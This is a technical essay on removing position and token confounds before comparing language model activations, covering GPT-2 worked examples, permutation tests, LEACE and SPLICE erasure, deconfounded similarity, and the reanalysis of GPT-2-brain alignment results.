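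Comparisons at the next couple of dozen positions also need care. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, reports that reconstruction error rises steeply from near zero over the first few tokens. Comparisons of texts shorter than about 25 tokens should match their lengths closely or use later positions.

Controlling for token identity matters even more in these models than in GPT-2, at least in the early layers. Without a position vector, the token accounts for all of the variance at the input, so two texts that end in a full stop have the same input vector at their final token, whatever their lengths. Llama 2 also shows signs of outliers, so the case for standardising coordinates is as strong as in GPT-2.

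Matching later positions exactly matters less in these models. They have no position matrix from which to read a period, and none of these studies found an oscillation along the text like GPT-2's. Du and colleagues did not match the position of the last token in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but this is a smaller flaw than it would be in GPT-2, provided that their texts were not very short. A position component with 1 percent of the variance can still outweigh a topic effect with half a percent, so it is worth estimating whenever the effect being studied is small.

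## Removing position and token effects before comparing texts

Suppose that each activation in some layer of GPT-2 is the sum of five vectors at right angles to each other: the overall mean, a position part, a token part, a topic part and everything else. Let their squared lengths be 60, 20, 12, 2 and 6, which add up to 100. Suppose also that the vectors for different positions, tokens or topics are unrelated, so that their inner products average 0. The mean contributes nothing to the variance, so topic accounts for 2 of the remaining 40, or 5 percent of the variance.

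Two activations on the same token at the same position have an expected cosine of 0.92, even if one text is about football and the other about politics. Two activations from football texts, on different tokens at different positions, have an expected cosine of only 0.62. The table shows how subtracting the shared parts changes these values.

| What has been subtracted | Same position and token, different topic | Same topic only | Same position, token and topic |
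|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Overall mean | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Mean and position | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Mean, position and token | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The topic part has a squared length of 2 in every row. Its cosine rises from 0.05 to 0.25 only because the rest of the vector gets shorter. We can also detect the topic without subtracting anything, by comparing only pairs on the same token at the same position. In the top row, such pairs have a cosine of 0.94 if they share a topic and 0.92 if they don't, and the difference of 0.02 is due to topic alone.

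### A control procedure

Real activations are less tidy than this, so the order of the steps and the data used for each one matter.

1. Leave out position 0. Its activation depends only on the first token, and it is so long that it would dominate every average and variance.
2. Match position and token by design where the question allows it. Matching cancels their effects whatever form these take, while subtraction assumes that the effects add up.
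3. Where matching is impossible, subtract the overall mean, the position component and the token component. Estimate all three from separate texts, and shrink the estimates for rare tokens, which are mostly noise.
4. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that rogue dimensions do not decide the result.
5. Compare pairs of texts that share the property with pairs that do not. Zero is a poor baseline, because some similarity common to all pairs usually survives the subtraction.
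6. Shuffle the property labels among texts that match on token and position, and repeat the comparison. This shows how large a difference chance would produce with both factors held fixed.
7. Report the similarities before and after each correction, since a cosine can rise merely because its denominator has fallen.

Some direct evidence for the first step comes from models with rotary encoding. Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to tell which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about. In Qwen-2.5-3B, probes at the positions that attracted the most attention were 22 percent accurate, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. In Mistral-7B, probes were about 40 percent accurate at the most informative positions, which attracted very little attention.

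Exact matching is fairly easy because the researcher chooses where each passage begins. To compare commas at position 100, one can find a comma in any long document and start the passage exactly 100 tokens before it. Tigges and colleagues achieved the same control with a fixed template, but this method works on ordinary prose. The last few tokens before the comma also affect the activation, so it helps to exclude pairs in which those tokens are the same. The result applies only to commas at that position, and repeating the test with full stops, "the" and "of" at several positions would show whether it generalises.

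*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* gives similar advice for image networks. It uses simulations to show that confounds in the images can give two systems high similarity scores even when they classify objects in qualitatively different ways. It recommends changing the images to remove the confounds.

### Estimating what to subtract

When matching would discard too much data, the quantity to compare is the remainder

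r = h − m − pos(t) − tok(w)

for an activation h on token w at position t. Tokens are not spread evenly over positions, so it is best to choose all the position and token components together, as the values that make the sum of |r|² over the fitting texts as small as possible. Each position should have its own vector, since a straight-line trend cannot follow the helix.

Subtracting position and token components creates false differences if they were estimated from the same activations being compared. If a token occurs twice in the sample, for example, subtracting the average of its two activations leaves two exactly opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1. With n occurrences, the average cosine is −1/(n − 1). For five occurrences that is −0.25, enough to cancel the topic effect in the opening example. Each document should therefore be used either to estimate the components or for the comparison,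 but not both.

Rare tokens remain a problem even with separate texts. Any error in the estimate of tok(w) is subtracted from every activation on w, which makes those activations look alike. A standard remedy is to shrink the estimate towards zero:

shrunken tok(w) = n/(n + k) × tok(w)

Here n is the number of times w occurs in the fitting texts, and k is the variance within tokens divided by the variance between them. With the numbers above and position already removed, k is 8/12. A token seen once keeps 60 percent of its estimated component, and one seen ten times keeps 94 percent.

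Shrinking has limited benefit when a token's effect is estimated from one occurrence. Without subtraction, the token contributes 12 to the expected inner product of two new activations on the same token. Subtracting the estimate replaces this with 8 from the estimate's error, which both activations share. Shrinking the estimate first lowers the total from error and leftover token effect to 4.8, still more than twice the topic's contribution of 2. The total falls to 0.16 only with about fifty occurrences. For rare tokens, dropping pairs that share the token is safer.

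Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, found the same limit when they removed the effect of a text's source from document embeddings (single vectors that each represent a whole document). Removing the source did not improve retrieval for English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. They suggest merging similar sources into broader categories. For GPT-2, one could merge the tokens "Goal", "goal" and "goals", or give all rare nouns a common component.

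Standardisation, which worked best of the four corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared, should come after subtracting the position and token components. A coordinate that varies mainly with position has a large standard deviation before the subtraction but may have a small one afterwards, so dividing by the original value would suppress whatever else the coordinate represents. The standard deviations, like the components, should come from the fitting texts.

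### Testing the difference

The test statistic can be simple:

D = (average cosine of same-topic pairs) − (average cosine of different-topic pairs)

Both texts in a pair should come from different documents. To test whether D is larger than chance would produce, the researcher shuffles the topic labels within each group of texts that have the same token at the same position, then recomputes D. After many such shuffles,

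p = (1 + number of shuffles with D at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Shuffling labels across the whole sample breaks their relation to position and token. If the football texts are shorter, the real labels correlate with position but the shuffled ones do not, so a position effect alone would produce a small p-value. Shuffling within groups matched on position and token preserves the relation. The groups can be approximate. Beyond position 100, ten neighbouring positions have such similar position vectors that they can usually form one group.

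A group whose texts all have the same topic contributes nothing to the test, because shuffling the topic labels within it leaves it unchanged. If every text with "goal" at the chosen position is about football, the sample provides no evidence about how topic affects the activations for that word. The number of groups that contain both topics is therefore worth reporting alongside p.

### When subtraction removes too little

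Subtracting a position component and a token component removes only each factor's average effect. Suppose the token part is 1.5 times its average size at early positions and half its average size at late ones. Subtracting the average then leaves half a token vector, which contributes 3 to the activation's remaining squared length of 11, while the topic contributes 2. Two early activations on the same token but different topics have a cosine of 3/11 = 0.27, while two that share only a topic have a cosine of 2/11 = 0.18. Although the subtraction removes most of the token effect, sharing a token still raises the similarity of early activations more than sharing a topic does.

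Estimating a separate token component for each range of positions would fix this if the tokens are common enough. Matching also fixes it, without further estimates.

Layer normalisation produces interactions of this kind. For example, suppose two activations have lengths 10 and 20 but identical position parts of length 4.47. Scaling each activation to length 1 reduces the position parts to 0.45 and 0.22. Subtracting their average leaves about 0.11 in each, with opposite signs, while the topic parts are now only 0.14 and 0.07 long. Researchers can avoid this problem by subtracting the components before scaling the activations. But every attention and MLP step in GPT-2 works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the position information a layer adds may already depend on the token.

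Subtracting the token component also leaves in place whatever attention has brought in from earlier words.

### When subtraction removes too much

The opposite error occurs when topic and vocabulary are correlated. Suppose that football and political texts are equally common and that every activation is taken at either "goal" or "vote". Nine in ten occurrences of "goal" are in football texts, and nine in ten of "vote" are in political texts. One coordinate is +1 in football texts and −1 in political texts, regardless of the token.

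The average for "goal" is nevertheless 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and for "vote" it is −0.8. Subtracting these averages gives the following values.

| Activation | Original | After subtracting the token average |
|---|---|---|
| "goal" in a football text | +1 | +0.2 |
| "vote" in a football text | +1 | +1.8 |
| "goal" in a political text | −1 | −1.8 |
| "vote" in a political text | −1 | −0.2 |

Subtracting the token averages reduces the gap between the average football activation and the average political one from 2 to 0.72, which removes most of a real topic effect. If "goal" occurred only in football texts and "vote" only in political texts, the gap would fall to 0.

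Fitting topic and token together gives the right answer here, because the few political texts that contain "goal" show that the word makes no difference. This works only if the topics' vocabularies overlap. If they don't, a topic effect of 1 and a token effect of 0 fit the data as well as the reverse, and so does any split in between.

Even with overlap, no regression can decide who gets the variance that topic and token share. Let the coordinate be aT + bW, where T is +1 for football and −1 for politics, and W is +1 for "goal" and −1 for "vote". If ρ is the correlation between T and W, then

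variance = a² + b² + 2abρ

With a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the variance is 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6. A regression recovers a and b correctly, but the 1.6 exists only because topic and token are correlated in this sample. Topic explains 90 percent of the variance when entered first and adds 10 percent when entered after token, and both figures are correct.

How to assign the shared part depends on the question. To test whether GPT-2 represents topic beyond the current word, a researcher should assign it to the token and report the 10 percent. The 90 percent is the right figure for how much GPT-2's activations differ between football and political texts, whatever the cause. Football writers use the word "goal" because they are writing about football, so treating vocabulary purely as a nuisance is also a choice. Reporting both figures shows how much the conclusion depends on this assignment.

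Estimating token components from a broad collection such as OpenWebText can reduce the problem, because many words have uses outside the two topics under study. But it won't eliminate the problem for a word like "midfielder", which almost always appears in text about football.

### Linear concept erasure

Subtracting averages requires knowing the position and token of every activation. Concept erasure instead learns one fixed transformation that removes a labelled property from any activation, including those without labels. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the transformation that does this with the smallest average squared change:

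erased h = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

The matrix W whitens the activations, giving them the same variance in every direction. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result removes those directions' contribution. Whitening first matters because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and it lets the method use the correlations between coordinates to preserve as much of the activations as possible.

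Belrose and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation. Subtracting jointly fitted position and token components gives the same guarantee on the fitting data, because the remainder averages zero at every position and for every token. The guarantee does not automatically extend to new texts in either case.

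For position and token identity in GPT-2, subtraction is usually the better choice. With k categories, LEACE can remove up to k − 1 directions. GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 coordinates, but there are 1,023 positions after the first and 50,257 tokens, so treating each position or token as a category could erase the whole activation. LEACE also accepts numerical labels, so position could be described by a dozen or so slow sine and cosine waves, but LEACE's guarantee would then cover only predictions scored by squared error. Tokens would need to be grouped coarsely, for example by part of speech.

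Erasure is more useful for changing activations while the model runs. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information before every layer of several models. In Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, prediction error rose from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.99 when they removed random directions. A predictor using only token frequencies would score 2.66. Either the erased directions held much more than part-of-speech information, or the later layers did not work properly on the altered activations. An older erasure method that does not account for correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.53, so the apparent importance of a property depends partly on the method used to remove it.

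Fan and colleagues applied LEACE to document similarity, which is closer to the problem here. They write each embedding as a sum of content, known confounders, unknown confounders and noise, then expand the inner product of two embeddings into terms for each pair of components. Only the content–content term measures similarity in content. On German and Italian summaries of the same Swiss court cases, one embedding model ranked the correct counterpart first for 18 percent of documents, and for 83 percent after they erased language from the embeddings. The improvement was larger when the leading principal component explained more of the variance (r = 0.79), which is encouraging for GPT-2, where position dominates the leading component in most layers.

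Their derivation assumes that content and confounders are uncorrelated. They point out that if the two are correlated, erasure can distort the content term, and that unknown confounders remain either way.

### Newer methods and the choice they cannot avoid

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that correlation between the wanted and unwanted labels forces a choice. The "goal" and "vote" example is enough to see why. Let μ₁ be the average football activation after erasure and μ₀ the average political one, and suppose that within each topic the word no longer makes any difference. The average over all occurrences of "goal" is then 0.9μ₁ + 0.1μ₀, and for "vote" it is 0.1μ₁ + 0.9μ₀. The difference between them is

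0.8(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is zero only if μ₁ = μ₀, which removes the difference between the topics. A transformation that keeps a linear trace of topic can therefore hide the word across the whole sample or within each topic, but not both.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that erases the unwanted property within each group of the wanted one. In the example, "goal" and "vote" do not differ within football texts or within political ones, so this version would leave the topic effect intact. In tests on chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under ordinary LEACE. After ordinary LEACE, the unwanted attribute was still detectable within groups in all four general image models they tested. Position or token information may therefore remain even when a probe fails to detect it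 on the whole sample.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, take a different approach, called SPLICE. If Σ_z is the covariance of the activations with the unwanted label and Σ_y their covariance with the wanted one, they look for the matrix Q that changes the activations least subject to

QΣ_z = 0 and QΣ_y = Σ_y

SPLICE suits someone who already knows that the model represents topic and wants to preserve that information. It is a poor test of whether the model represents topic, because the covariance with topic that it preserves includes any part due to vocabulary. Holstege and colleagues prove that a newly trained linear classifier without regularisation makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. But the two methods can give different cosines, so comparing them by probe accuracy may lead to a different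 conclusion from comparing them by similarity.

All of these methods need labels for the unwanted property. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to avoid this, which are removing the leading principal component and using clusters of embeddings as labels. On Swiss court summaries in three languages, clusters worked as well as the true language labels. On US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, clusters left the source more detectable than true labels did, but retrieval was almost as good (79 percent of counterparts in the top ten, against 80 percent with true labels).

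Position and token are always known in GPT-2, so there is no need to guess them. Label-free methods might help with confounders that nobody recorded, such as the author or the layout of a web page, but they may remove whatever varies most, which could be the topic. Kiepura and colleagues also found that a nonlinear classifier could sometimes recover a confounder well when a linear one was close to chance. Subtracting averages has the same weakness. If activations vary more at early positions than at late ones, equalising the averages doesn't remove that difference in spread.

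### Deconfounded similarity

A researcher might compare the whole pattern of similarities among many texts to see whether two layers, or two models, group the texts in the same way. Two layers could agree simply because both group texts by their last token.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct the pattern and leave the activations alone. Let K be the table of similarities between every pair of inputs in one layer, and K⁰ the same table computed from the raw inputs. They estimate how much of K follows from K⁰ and keep the rest:

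dK = K − αK⁰, with α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

They then compare the corrected tables of the two networks, for example by rank correlation. In a demonstration with image networks, two networks with heavily randomised weights had a similarity of 0.99 before the correction, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. The correction lowered these values to 0.43 and 0.72, respectively.

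The same idea extends to GPT-2 with one table for position and another for token. For inner products between activations i and j, one can fit

Kᵢⱼ = a + b × (same position) + c × (same token) + d × (same topic) + error

where each bracket is 1 or 0. With the squared lengths from the opening example, and if position, token and topic vary independently, the fit gives 60, 20, 12 and 2. In practice, the cosine between two position components would be better than a simple match, since neighbouring positions are alike. Every text appears in many pairs, so the errors are not independent, and a significance test has to shuffle whole texts.

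This approach suits conclusions about groups of texts or about two models. It can't produce a corrected activation to use in a probe or an intervention. It also has the problem of shared variance, because if football texts share words, c and d can both account for the same similarities.

The correction is also less useful in deeper layers. In the fourth of eight blocks, it let Cui and colleagues distinguish all the pairs of related networks from randomised ones, compared with at most 28 percent using the uncorrected measure. From the fifth block onwards it hardly helped. They suggest that the effect of the input is no longer simply additive by then. For GPT-2's later layers, the token table should therefore use exact matches or token components from the same layer, since the original token vectors are a poor guide to how those layers represent a token.

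### A precedent from brain recordings

Neuroscientists have had to correct a prominent result about GPT-2 for position and word identity. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues used the activations of 43 language models to predict people's brain activity as they read or listened to the same texts. GPT-2 XL did best and, in one dataset, appeared to explain all the variance that was not noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting upcoming words.

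*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the study's three datasets, focusing on two experiments in which people read short passages in a brain scanner. The original analysis had put sentences from the same passage in both the training and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so a model can do well on such a test just by representing neighbouring sentences similarly. Feghhi and colleagues built predictors that encoded only which sentences were close together in a passage, and these outperformed GPT-2 XL in both experiments.

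They then kept each passage entirely in the training or the test data and added simple predictors one group at a time. For each set, they computed the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that the simple predictors also explain:

share = 1 − (R² of simple predictors with GPT-2 − R² of simple predictors alone) / (R² of GPT-2 alone)

| Simple predictors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
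| Sentence position and sentence length | 39% | 61% |
| With static word vectors added | 81% | 90% |
| With word senses added | 86% | 93% |
| With sentence structure added | 90% | 98% |

GPT-2 XL alone explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in the recordings, so all these shares are parts of a small total. The formula also attributes to the simple predictors any variance they share with GPT-2, which is the cautious choice for claiming that GPT-2 captures something beyond them.

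An untrained GPT-2 XL had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, which some researchers read as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like. Sentence position and length accounted for 98 and 100 percent of what the untrained model explained. Its position vectors are random, but they still give sentences at the same place in a passage similar activations. Sentence length has an effect because the researchers summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence. The first MLP step gives every token a contribution in a common direction, so the sum grows with the number of words.

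Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to a much wider range of models and methods. The work first appeared in 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Position and the rate at which words arrived, plus static word vectors in one dataset, accounted for more than 80 percent of what GPT-2 XL explained in every dataset and nearly all of it in one. In the reading experiments, adding GPT-2 XL to these predictors significantly improved the prediction at only 3.4 percent of brain locations. The main findings held for three other models, including Llama and RWKV, which have no learned position vectors, so a model can benefit from this confound without them.

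Removing position effects may remove too much here too. Hadidi and colleagues note that many passages in one experiment present their information in a similar order, and that many sentences in another dataset share a grammatical structure, so some of the variance they assign to position may reflect content that tends to occur at particular places. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets, and point out that many other studies of language models and the brain avoided the faulty split and controlled for simple confounds. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither word predictability nor the compression of the representations could explain which layers predicted it best, which leaves stable correspondences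 in word meaning as a plausible explanation.
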